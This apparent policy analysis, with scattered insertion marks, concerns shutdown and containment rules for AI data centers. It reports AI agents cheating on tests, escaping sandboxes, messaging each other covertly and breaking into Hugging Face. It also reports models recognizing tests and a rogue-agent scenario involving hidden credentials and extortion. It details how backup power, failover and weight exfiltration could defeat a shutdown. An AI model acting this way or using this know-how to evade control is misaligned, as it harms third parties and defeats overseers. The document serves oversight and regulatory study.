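Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory. The BMW, also a diesel, stayed near the limit on real roads, so ordinary differences between laboratory and road driving did not explain the Volkswagens' high emissions. The EPA later put Volkswagen's emissions at up to 40 times the limit, or about 2.8 grams per mile.

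Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models. The threat to withhold approval apparently had more effect than a year of questions about cars already sold. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat the tests. The company agreed to a US settlement of up to $14.7 billion in 2016 and pleaded guilty to criminal charges the next year.

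The EPA told all carmakers that it would add tests under other driving conditions. The European Union began requiring road tests for new models in 2017, but because road conditions vary, it initially allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. Realistic tests, including unannounced shutdown trials, may need a wider tolerance. For example, a regulator could allow 12 minutes in an unannounced trial and 10 in a scheduled one.

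The case does not show that a prescriptive rule would have done better. An inspector with a checklist would have found all the necessary equipment in the cars, including catalytic systems that removed nitrogen oxides, but software controlled how much that equipment did. An AI cluster could have the same weakness if its management software could block the signal to open its breakers.

Outsiders could check Volkswagen's results because anyone can rent a car and drive it, but they would need a legal right of access to test the shutdown of an AI company's cluster. Regulators could also use records from unplanned events. If a fault forced the operator to stop a hall, the power readings would show how long the stop took when nobody had prepared for a test. Some AI models can also recognize tests, so the model, as well as the operator, may behave differently during one.

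### New Zealand's leaking homes

New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a performance-based code under its Building Act of 1991. Roofs and outside walls had to keep out water that could cause dampness or damage, and structural parts generally had to last at least 50 years. Builders could follow an "acceptable solution," a published method that automatically counted as compliance, or persuade an official that another design would work. Local councils checked the plans and buildings, and the law let owners hire private certifiers.

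Over the next decade, builders put up thousands of houses with plaster-like cladding fixed directly to the frame. Many had complicated roofs, little or no overhang to keep rain off the walls, and no gap behind the cladding for water to drain away. From 1998 the accepted methods allowed untreated pine in the walls. When water got in, it stayed there, and the frames rotted.

In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes had leaked or would leak, with a range of 22,000 to 89,000. It put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 per home. Peter Dyer's book *Rottenomics* (2019) gives a much higher figure of NZ$47 billion. The estimates differ so widely partly because rot can stay hidden behind a wall for years.

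The government's building authority appointed an inquiry in 2002 under Don Hunn, a former head of the public service. It found that designers, builders, materials suppliers and inspectors had all contributed to a systemic failure. It also criticized the code for giving too little guidance on how to keep water out, and officials for approving new designs without good evidence that they would last. But the inquiry did not recommend abandoning performance-based rules. The political scientist Peter May argued in 2003 that the main weakness was accountability, since the system gave builders more freedom without making anyone clearly responsible for the result.

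Two facts make it hard to blame the outcome-based form alone. An approved method allowed untreated timber, so builders could follow it exactly and still end up with rotten walls. Many apartment buildings also leaked in British Columbia in the same period, under a more prescriptive code. Their designs shared many features with New Zealand's, including walls that trapped water.

New Zealand kept the performance-based code but made its approved methods more detailed. From 2004, the standard method for outside walls included a score based on features such as wind exposure, height and eaves width, and higher scores required a drained gap behind the cladding. The approved methods also called again for treated timber in most outside walls. A new Building Act introduced licenses for builders and accreditation for the authorities that approve their work.

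For AI clusters, the case is more relevant to containment than to shutdown. An inspector could not know whether a new wall would still be dry in ten years, and compliance with a duty to keep a model's weights from escaping would be just as hard to check. The regulator would need to specify some of the barriers or examine how the operator chose them.

The scoring system could be adapted for shutdown rules. A simple cluster with no batteries in its racks might need only one way to cut the power, while one with rack batteries and duplicate power paths might need two. Small operators would get clear instructions, and the regulator would not have to impose the most expensive design on everyone. But as the untreated timber showed, an error in an approved design can spread to every site that uses it. Operators will have little reason to look for the error if following the design guarantees compliance.

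Many of the building companies had closed by the time the owners sued, so local councils paid much of the compensation. A small firm that rents machines to run a powerful model could close just as easily, which would raise the same question of who pays.

### A rule that is judged to have worked

The four cases support the modest conclusions that required equipment can fail when someone needs it and that a company can meet a target in the test without meeting it in normal use. They can't show which form of rule fails more often, because all four are famous for going wrong, and nobody holds an inquiry when a shutdown works.

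Salem alone makes the shutdown systems of Westinghouse reactors look much less reliable than they are. The NRC review counts one complete failure in 4,975 demands on these systems up to 1983, including tests. By 1995 there had been 10,182 demands and still only one complete failure.

The review also judges the 1984 rule a success. Plants installed the required equipment, and it cost the industry about $166 million instead of the expected $354 million, largely because it caused fewer unwanted shutdowns than the NRC had feared. The method for estimating risk multiplies how often a reactor needs an automatic scram by the chance that the scram fails and the chance that the backup measures then fail too. For Westinghouse reactors, the figures were:

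| | Forecast in 1983 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scrams per reactor per year | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a scram fails | 3.0 in 100,000 | 2.1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that the backup measures fail | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Dangerous failures per reactor per year | 5.8 in a million | 0.5 in a million |

Almost all of the improvement came from needing fewer scrams. The 1984 rule did not require this, but the NRC had recommended it alongside the rule, and the industry had already begun working on it. The comparison can't show how much the backup equipment helped, because the forecast assumed that plants would install it, so both columns include its benefit. The NRC nevertheless infers that the equipment reduced the risk less than the recommendation did.

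The other figures also need caution. The review counts only automatic scrams, and operators were increasingly shutting reactors down by hand before the automatic system acted. Including manual scrams would roughly double the later rate. The estimated chance of failure comes from a model of the system's components. Dividing one failure by 10,182 demands instead gives 9.8 in 100,000, nearly five times as high. With that figure, the final result would be about 2.3 in a million, still within the NRC's goal of ten in a million.

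Lochbaum attributes the decline in scrams to plants gradually fixing faulty equipment and procedures, not to the 1984 rule. He thinks the NRC's orders after Salem and an earlier failure in Alabama did more for reliability than the rule did. In the Alabama failure, in 1980, operators at the Browns Ferry plant pressed the shutdown buttons three times without fully inserting all the rods, and the reactor took nearly 15 minutes to shut down completely. Lochbaum calls the rule "too little, too late" and classes it as over-regulation. His judgment is notable because his organization is better known for demanding stricter rules, but his judgment depends on a guess about what plants would have done without the rule.

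For AI clusters, the safest inference is that preventing emergencies can reduce risk as much as improving the response. If better monitoring halved the number of times an operator had to stop a dangerous system, it would reduce the risk as much as halving the chance that the stop fails. Nobody can yet fill in the table for AI, because AI operators have published nothing comparable to the thousands of tests and real shutdowns that the nuclear industry could count.

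The NRC also had unusually good conditions for writing a prescriptive rule. Four manufacturers had built the reactors, and the plants would run for decades with much the same equipment. Even so, the technology changed in ways the rule's drafters had not considered. Operators began leaving fuel in reactors longer, which distorted some fuel assemblies and caused control rods to drop slowly or incompletely. In 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules, including alternatives to some long-standing prescriptive requirements, according to Power Magazine. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in the agency's announcement that its regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies."

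## Why cutting grid power may not stop a data center

Data centers have batteries and generators to keep them running when the grid supply fails, so cutting grid power may not stop them. It is still probably the best-known idea for stopping an AI system that has escaped control. A prescriptive rule could require a remote-controlled breaker on the line that feeds each cluster and let the utility open it in an emergency. The utility could do this without the operator's help, and an AI system inside the cluster would have trouble reaching a breaker outside it.

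Colgan and colleagues, who work mainly on energy politics and international relations, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could currently cut an escaped AI system's power quickly within the law. If companies would not act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go through the courts, and cutting grid power would be a weak fallback.

### The last step on a six-step ladder

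Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to a rogue AI as a ladder:

| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company running the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and revoke its passwords and keys | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds credentials that no human knows about |
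| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, building owner | One missed link is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
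| 6. Disconnect the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Disconnecting the grid comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive step. Officials would consider it only if the earlier steps had failed. Those steps could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the AI system has turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it, or because the people in charge don't agree in time that they have lost control.

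If each of these had an independent 1 in 10 chance of happening, all four would coincide once in 10,000 emergencies. Colgan and colleagues argue that they are not independent, because a capable system could cause them by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. Such a system would therefore try to make all four happen together.

The paper's main scenario is deliberately moderate, since officials might ignore the legal obstacles if civilization were threatened. In it, the firm from the first section adapts a licensed model and runs it on rented machines. The firm's AI agent breaks into utilities and hospitals and creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what the agent can reach. It then extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. A power cut is attractive here because officials could identify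 the hardware and no developer could stop the software.

The building's owner could stop the machines much more effectively than the utility could, by opening breakers downstream of the batteries. Officials would turn to the utility mainly if the owner refused or could not be reached. An owner who refused to open the breakers would presumably also refuse to turn off the generators, so cutting grid power would be least effective when officials most needed it.

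The white paper identifies five reasons a power shutdown order might fail, including backup power, legal and institutional uncertainty, and the difficulty of finding the machines. The sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train it. At the hypothetical cluster's power draw per accelerator, 72 accelerators would use about 120 kilowatts, which a utility could easily mistake for an ordinary commercial load.

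### Data centers that left the grid

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230,000-volt power line in Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest concentrations of data centers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid. Its *Incident Review* reports that automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but about 1,500 megawatts of load left the grid, all of it data centers. The load was spread across about 60 connections, which lost between 2 and 85 megawatts each (Bauer, 2025, *Data Center Event*).

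The data centers' own equipment had switched them to backup power, without any utility disconnecting them. This happened mostly at the third fault, 16 seconds after the first, because many sites leave the grid after three voltage dips in a minute. About 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours.

A larger disturbance followed on July 22, 2026, when a conductor pulled free from its fitting on another 230,000-volt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused overheating. About 3,800 megawatts of load moved to backup power, equivalent to 38 of the hypothetical 100-megawatt clusters. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest such transfer PJM had experienced. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM puts an earlier event, in February 2025, at about 1,500 megawatts, though Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose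 Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes a NERC engineer's figure of 1,800.

These events are good evidence that data centers can leave the grid within seconds and keep working, but weaker evidence of how long they can do so. In both July events, the grid supply was still available, and the sites disconnected because of their own protective settings. In 2026, the sites returned to the grid within half an hour, long before fuel could run short. NERC also relied on the owners' accounts of what their equipment had done, and neither investigation counted servers that failed during the switch from grid power.

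Data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, ran on backup power for several days after a substation fire in the summer of 2025, according to Gottlieb's newsletter article *Data Centers and Outages*, which cites the state's environmental agency. If the sites had about 48 hours of fuel, trucks must have brought more.

Cutting grid power could work well at some AI clusters. A training site with no UPS would stop when the grid supply failed, and it would stay off if it had no generators. But a rule written for such sites would fail at those designed to serve customers without interruption.

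### What a sudden loss of load does to the grid

A grid has to match generation and consumption from moment to moment. When a large load disconnects, power stations briefly produce too much, and the frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. If either rises far enough, it can damage equipment or cause more disconnections.

The second kind of damage happened in 2026. Within about half a minute of a fault, 2,970 megawatts of data center load disconnected from the grid, and the loss of load raised the voltage. About a minute later, the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. The frequency reached 60.092 hertz, compared with 60.047 in 2024. PJM cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. 404 Media reported that lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago.

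Shutting down one cluster would have a much smaller effect. In the two July events, frequency rose by roughly 0.024 to 0.031 hertz for every 1,000 megawatts of load lost. At that rate, stopping the hypothetical cluster would raise the frequency by about 0.003 hertz, although the local voltage might still need attention.

If a developer ran its models on 5,000 megawatts of clusters on the same grid, stopping them all instantly would exceed the 2026 record. With ten minutes to comply, the clusters' operator could warn the grid operator and then reduce the load by 500 megawatts a minute. An outcome-based rule permits this, but a rule requiring all the breakers to be opened together would not. Cutting grid power is worse still, because the grid loses the whole load while the accelerators keep running on generators.

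Restarting needs similar care, because thousands of megawatts of demand returning at once could cause a power shortage. NERC recommends that agreements with large customers set how fast they reconnect. A shutdown order could also include a restart schedule.

Grid regulators now want data centers to stay connected during brief faults, which engineers call "riding through" them. On July 16, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for computing loads by December 31. PJM expects minimum ride-through requirements in 2027. These requirements could conflict with a fail-safe shutdown system whose breakers open whenever they lose a control signal, because a regional communications failure could then disconnect dozens of clusters at once. The drafters of a shutdown rule would need to consult the grid regulator before requiring that design.

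### Federal orders to run without the grid

The federal government has started to treat data centers' backup power as a reserve for other electricity customers. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy issue emergency orders about electricity supply. On January 24, 2026, the secretary authorized the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, to direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). The secretary issued similar orders for PJM and Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas, two days later.

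The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) shows that the department continued to authorize the use of backup generators through the summer and into October. Counting extensions, it did so at least 15 times in ten months, for four grid operators and utilities.

The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), issued during a July heat wave, allowed PJM to call on backup generators only as a last resort, just before or during the stage at which it would start cutting off ordinary customers. It exempted hospitals, emergency call centers, water treatment plants and similar sites. The department estimated that "tens of gigawatts" of backup generation was available, mostly unused.

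The orders authorized the use of generators, but the generators did not necessarily run. On the evening of July 2, PJM came close to using its powers under the previous order but did not have to. The orders show that officials expect data centers to keep working without the grid, and that this ability has become useful to the public. A shutdown law that made generators easy to disable would have to keep them available during a heat wave.

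An operator could receive an order to run its generators and an order to stop its AI in the same week. The two mostly don't conflict in practice, because a stopped cluster uses no grid power and so relieves the grid at least as much as one running on diesel. But the July order requires the generators to operate when PJM calls on them, so a shutdown law should state that an order to stop takes precedence.

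### The breaker that Texas requires

Texas Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), which took effect in June 2025, creates something close to a mandatory remote disconnect. Its purpose is to share blackouts more fairly. An energy executive quoted by Utility Dive recalled that during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, millions of households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running.

The central clause of the Texas Utilities Code's *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2025) requires utilities to have a protocol for curtailing the load of customers that connect directly to the high-voltage transmission network after December 31, 2025. The protocol applies during "firm load shed," when the grid operator orders blackouts to prevent a wider collapse, and includes installing "any necessary equipment or technology" before the customer is connected. Certain critical industrial customers and natural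 gas facilities are exempt.

Utility Dive gives a threshold of 75 megawatts for this duty, but the clause itself contains none. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) shows where the figure applies:

| Provision | Which customers |
|---|---|
| Equipment and a protocol for curtailment | New transmission-voltage customers, with no minimum size |
| Disclosure of backup generators, and orders to use them or reduce load | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts, or a lower figure set by the regulator |
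| Payment for reducing demand, with at least 24 hours' notice | Volunteers with demand of at least 75 megawatts |

The equipment clause has two strengths as a model for AI shutdowns. It requires the equipment to be in place before the site opens, when it costs least to add. It also puts the duty on the utility, so disconnection need not depend on the customer's software or cooperation, although the utility must consult the customer where feasible. The clause is only partly prescriptive, because "any necessary equipment" lets the utility choose the breaker and the control system.

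On July 23, 2026, Texas's Public Utility Commission approved an arrangement to place a data center beside a power plant. Utility Dive reports that the data center must be able to curtail its full load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, with a breaker physically disconnecting it if necessary. Combining a measurable result with a prescribed fallback is sensible for an AI rule too, but the rule would also have to address the power plant, since the cluster could remain connected to it after the breaker to the grid opens.

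Under SB 6, once ERCOT has used up nearly all its market options in an emergency, it can order that a large customer either run its backup generators or reduce its load. Both free the same amount of electricity for households. Only reducing load would help with an AI shutdown, and only if the building's total power use fell, not just the power it drew from the grid.

The disclosure rule would be more useful to someone planning a shutdown, because the utility and ERCOT would learn which sites have generators. An analysis of the House version, published by the Texas Legislature, defines backup facilities as those able to serve at least half of a site's demand. If the hypothetical cluster had generators for 40 percent of its load, it could fall outside that definition and still keep 24,000 of its 60,000 accelerators running.

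### Two rules applied to the same cluster

Suppose a rule requires the hypothetical cluster to be disconnected from the grid within ten minutes of an emergency order. An alternative rule requires that no accelerator be running after ten minutes. The order arrives at noon on Monday, and under the first rule the utility opens its breaker immediately.

| Time | Accelerators running under the grid rule | Accelerators running under the accelerator rule |
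|---|---|---|
| Monday, 12:00:01 | 60,000, on batteries | Up to 60,000 |
| Monday, 12:01 | 60,000, on generators | Up to 60,000 |
| Monday, 12:10 | 60,000, and the rule is satisfied | None |
| Tuesday, noon | 60,000 | None |
| Wednesday, shortly after noon | None, unless someone has delivered fuel | None |

Under the grid rule, the cluster would do about 2.9 million accelerator-hours of work after the order, worth $8.6 million at $3 an hour. An inspector watching the utility's meter would see it fall to zero in the first second and could truthfully record full compliance. To check the accelerator rule, the inspector would have to measure power at the racks, downstream of every battery.

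The fuel could last longer than two days, because that figure assumes full load. Each of the 40 power pods in the Argonne plan has its own generator and tank, so someone who wanted to keep one model running could use the pods one at a time, with 1,500 accelerators in each. The fuel would then last 80 days, if we ignore the power needed for shared cooling and networks and the difficulty of moving the model from pod to pod.

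The backup generators that protect customers from outages would also keep a rogue system running after a grid cut, and generator failures would do little to stop it. If each of 40 generators had an independent 1 percent chance of failing to start, there would be a 33 percent chance that at least one failed, but one failure would stop only 2.5 percent of the accelerators.

Officials could block fuel deliveries. If the generators burned 70 gallons of diesel per megawatt-hour, a plausible rate, the cluster would need 168,000 gallons a day, or about 20 tanker loads. Police could easily spot that many trucks, but even if they stopped them all, the cluster could still run at full load for two days on the fuel it already had.

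Unlike a grid breaker, the accelerator rule works only if the operator obeys. Legislators could combine the two approaches by requiring operators to meet the ten-minute limit and to install a generator lockout that officials can reach from outside the building. With the lockout engaged and the grid breaker open, the cluster would have only battery power. The lockout would have to act on all 40 generators, stop any that were already running, and work independently of the building's management software. It would also need protection from saboteurs, since anyone who triggered it during a blackout could stop the cluster.

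### Who may order the power off

Neither rule is much use unless an official has the legal power to invoke it, and Section 202(c) probably does not grant that power. The July order quotes it as allowing the secretary to require the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy." A rogue AI attacking power stations might count as an emergency under the law, but the listed remedies are ways of supplying electricity. Using them to cut off one customer's power would probably lead to a lawsuit.

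SB 6 lets Texas utilities disconnect a customer, but only during a power shortage. At other times, a utility could have a working breaker outside an AI cluster but no authority under that clause to open it.

The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* suggests another approach, in which a city grants a data center energy approval only on the condition that the city may reduce or cut its power in an emergency. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, has heat waves in mind, but the condition could also mention loss of control. It would be easiest to impose on new sites, whose owners still need the city's approval. The utility or the state regulator might also have to agree, and the condition would have to cover on-site generators.

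The AI Kill Switch Act would give the federal government authority over the company, not its power supply, and DW notes that it does not involve a physical switch. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. Their objection is fair to the American bill but less so to the rejected British amendment, which required infrastructure and exercises. However, the white paper covers only US authority.

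Grid regulation may incidentally solve part of the problem. NERC's draft rules would require registration by the owners and operators of computing sites of at least 50 megawatts that are connected at 100,000 volts or more. That would give officials a list of the largest sites and the companies responsible for them, which they would badly need in an emergency. But the 120-kilowatt group of accelerators that could run a copy of a model is about 400 times too small to be listed.

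### When the model runs at another site

Companies commonly run an online service from several data centers, so that if one fails, software moves its work to the others. This is called failover. Unless staff turned it off first, an emergency shutdown could trigger failover and move a dangerous model's work to another data center. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes the general point that strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull."

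Suppose a developer runs a model on four clusters like the hypothetical one, each at 70 percent of capacity. If one stopped, the other three could take over all its work by running at about 93 percent. The stopped cluster would comply with a rule that no accelerator in it may run after ten minutes, but the model's users might barely notice. An outcome-based rule should cover every machine the developer uses to run the model, including rented ones. Adding more grid breakers would not solve the problem, because the shutdown order has to reach all the sites before the work is transferred between them.

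An AI agent might also move to other devices before the power is cut. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device, and that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can do this faster than people can detect it and issue an order. A limit on how long a shutdown may take shortens only the delay after the order.

The order of the steps can matter more than their speed. Staff could first disable failover and disconnect the outside network links, then stop the accelerators. With every link closed, a cluster still running on its generators could not communicate with anyone outside. But a single forgotten link of 93 megabits per second, slower than many home internet services, could transmit all 2 terabytes of the model's weights in 48 hours.

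## Containment specifications and the escapes of 2026

A containment rule has to work before any emergency, because a shutdown order may come too late if a model's weights can leave through a forgotten network connection. The rule could specify network isolation, which separates the machines holding the model from the internet, and a limit on how much data can leave through any remaining connections. It could also specify physical controls, which stop people from walking out with a disk, and secured hardware, which keeps the weights unreadable to someone who breaks into the computers around the accelerators.

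Security experts designed most of these measures to stop thieves from copying a model. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. A rule that only protects the weights would have done little to prevent these break-ins.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the work on protecting weights builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. The report defines five security levels by the attackers a system should withstand, and each level adds measures to those of the level below.

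| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, sweeps for unauthorized devices, two independent layers of security |
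| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, trial attempts to steal the weights, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Each definition describes an outcome that a regulator can't measure, because no inspector can order a realistic attack by a foreign intelligence service. The listed measures are a substitute, and RAND describes them as closer to the prescriptive approach. Under more flexible frameworks, companies can reach very different conclusions about what good security requires, and the public may suffer if a company is wrong. But RAND also warns that a fixed list can distract a company from its own weak points, and it did not intend its lists as a complete standard.

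The experts disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, so a legislator could write SL2 into law with some confidence. But SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and an AI agent already running inside a cluster is more like a disgruntled employee than an outside hacker.

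### A draft standard for the highest level

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for it. The nonprofit task force behind the draft wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things companies can't add at short notice.

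The draft requires a network with no outside connections. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and run only approved, signed software. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Larger transfers must go on encrypted disks. Only people with the highest level of vetting may enter secure areas without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. Traffic between facilities passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, which reduces the risk of a common-cause failure like the one that disabled both breakers at Salem.

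Most of this is prescriptive, but the data limit is closer to outcome-based. Operators must set it low enough that copying the weights would take unacceptably long, given the model's size and the likely attackers. The draft gives no minimum time, so a regulator adopting it would have to add one.

The single-facility requirement could prevent developers from training one model at several sites. Such training requires exchanging large amounts of data between the sites, and the draft says its limits might make this infeasible. One speculative alternative is to carry disks between the sites every day. A legislator who copied this requirement into law might therefore restrict how companies train their models as well as how they protect them.

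According to the draft, a misaligned model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the cluster. Many defenses against foreign states would also help against such a model, but this first version includes no measures specific to it.

US government work is at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), analyzes threats and security gaps and makes basic recommendations. NIST took comments until September 25. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, connects the draft to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

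### How much protection a data limit gives

The time needed to copy the hypothetical cluster's 2 terabytes of weights depends on the speed of the outgoing connection:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

The limit only slows the theft, so someone still has to notice it. At 10 gigabits per second, staff would have less than half an hour to detect the copying, work out what it was and cut the connection. At 100 megabits, the copying would take 44 hours, so even a team that reviewed its traffic once a day would probably have a chance to intervene. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that the limit has to cover every outgoing connection from every place where the operator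 stores the weights. Two links of 100 megabits each would cut the time to 22 hours.

The size of the weights is uncertain too. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) finds that attackers could compress weights much further than companies normally do, so any limit needs a wide margin.

An operator could also cap the total amount of data that leaves. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, an attacker cannot have stolen more than that by any method. Ten gigabytes is 0.5 percent of the hypothetical model's uncompressed weights. Unlike most security measures, this cap also works against attacks that nobody anticipated.

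RAND reports that experts disagreed sharply about limiting output. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

Both views could be right for different clusters. Suppose each of the 60,000 accelerators produces 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second for customers, at four bytes per token. The cluster would send 1.9 gigabits of text per second, and a thief using that capacity could copy the weights in 2.3 hours. A limit of 100 megabits per second would block about 95 percent of the customers' text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the text more heavily, or letting the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model that writes the full reply.

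A cluster used for training or internal research serves no customers, so it could probably tolerate a much tighter limit. Unreleased models are therefore the easiest to protect with such a limit.

According to regulatory theory, management-based rules suit containment because nobody can observe a copy of a model leaving the cluster. A limit on outgoing data makes part of the problem measurable, since an inspector could try to send a large file of random data out of the cluster and time the transfer. Thiergart and colleagues require operators to run tests of this kind but let them decide how often.

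A network limit does not stop an employee from carrying data out on a disk, since 2 terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive. It also does little to prevent harmful actions that need hardly any data. Even a 1-megabit connection can carry 125 kilobytes every second, enough to send a stolen password or an instruction to a power station's control system. To prevent those actions, an operator would have to close the connection completely or control what passes through it.

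### Objectives with room for alternatives

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is more flexible. AI companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its security section, which applies to the most capable models, each company sets a goal naming the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders, non-state outside groups, and any other attackers the company should expect.

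An appendix lists measures under objectives such as protecting unreleased weights. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The code also counts models as possible insiders.

The EU's clause is an equivalence clause, like the American rule on boron injection in reactors, but it is harder to apply. Two data limits are easy to compare because anyone can calculate how long each would delay a thief. Judging whether closer monitoring of staff makes up for fewer background checks is much harder, so a regulator would have to rely on the company's reasoning, as it would under a management-based rule.

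The code also leaves more to the company's judgment than RAND's levels do. Two companies with similar models might disagree about whether to expect attacks by foreign intelligence services. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta announced in 2025 that it would not.

### Controls built into the chips

Some containment measures have to be built into the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that decrypt weights only inside the chip, refuse to run unauthorized software and resist physical tampering. An intruder who controlled the surrounding computer then could not read the weights. According to the draft, current chips do not fully meet these requirements, and new hardware security features take years to develop. Companies could not comply with a law that required all of these features immediately, because no chip on sale fully provides them.

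The Chip Security Act, an American bill, has the narrower purpose of stopping restricted chips from reaching countries such as China. As introduced in May 2025, it would have the Commerce Department require, before export, a way of verifying each covered chip's location. Exporters would also have to report credible signs that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

The bill specifies a function but no particular technique, requiring only that methods be feasible and appropriate. It sets no standard for how accurate the location must be or how often anyone must check it, so a system that correctly identified a chip's country once a year might comply. That makes it mostly a capability requirement, like the shutdown duty in the AI Kill Switch Act.

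Location checks would not contain a model. A chip could report an approved address while running stolen weights, and an export rule would not cover chips that stay in the United States. The checks could help officials find hardware after a model had spread if companies kept using them after delivery, but a shutdown law would need to provide for that separately.

### The models that left their tests

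The most serious of the 2026 escapes happened at OpenAI, during a test of how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software and had its own internet connection.

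According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for answers elsewhere. They used previously unknown flaws in the internal service to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

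An unreleased research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

The two OpenAI accounts give this timeline:

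| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices some of this activity |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the test |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity knocks out the internal service, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| July 7–8 | Tests resume after repairs, and agents reach the internet by a new route |
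| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them to the intrusion |
| July 23 | OpenAI's teams report that they have shut down every job using that family of models |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds another version of the model still in use and shuts it down |

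The last two entries also matter for shutdown rules. OpenAI learned the extent of the problem gradually, so the delay does not show how fast it could have stopped the models had it tried to do so at once. But it overlooked a version for six days after the reported shutdown. A trial that timed how quickly 60,000 accelerators stop would not expose this weakness. An operator needs a complete list of where a model is running to stop it without stopping everything else.

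After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the access.

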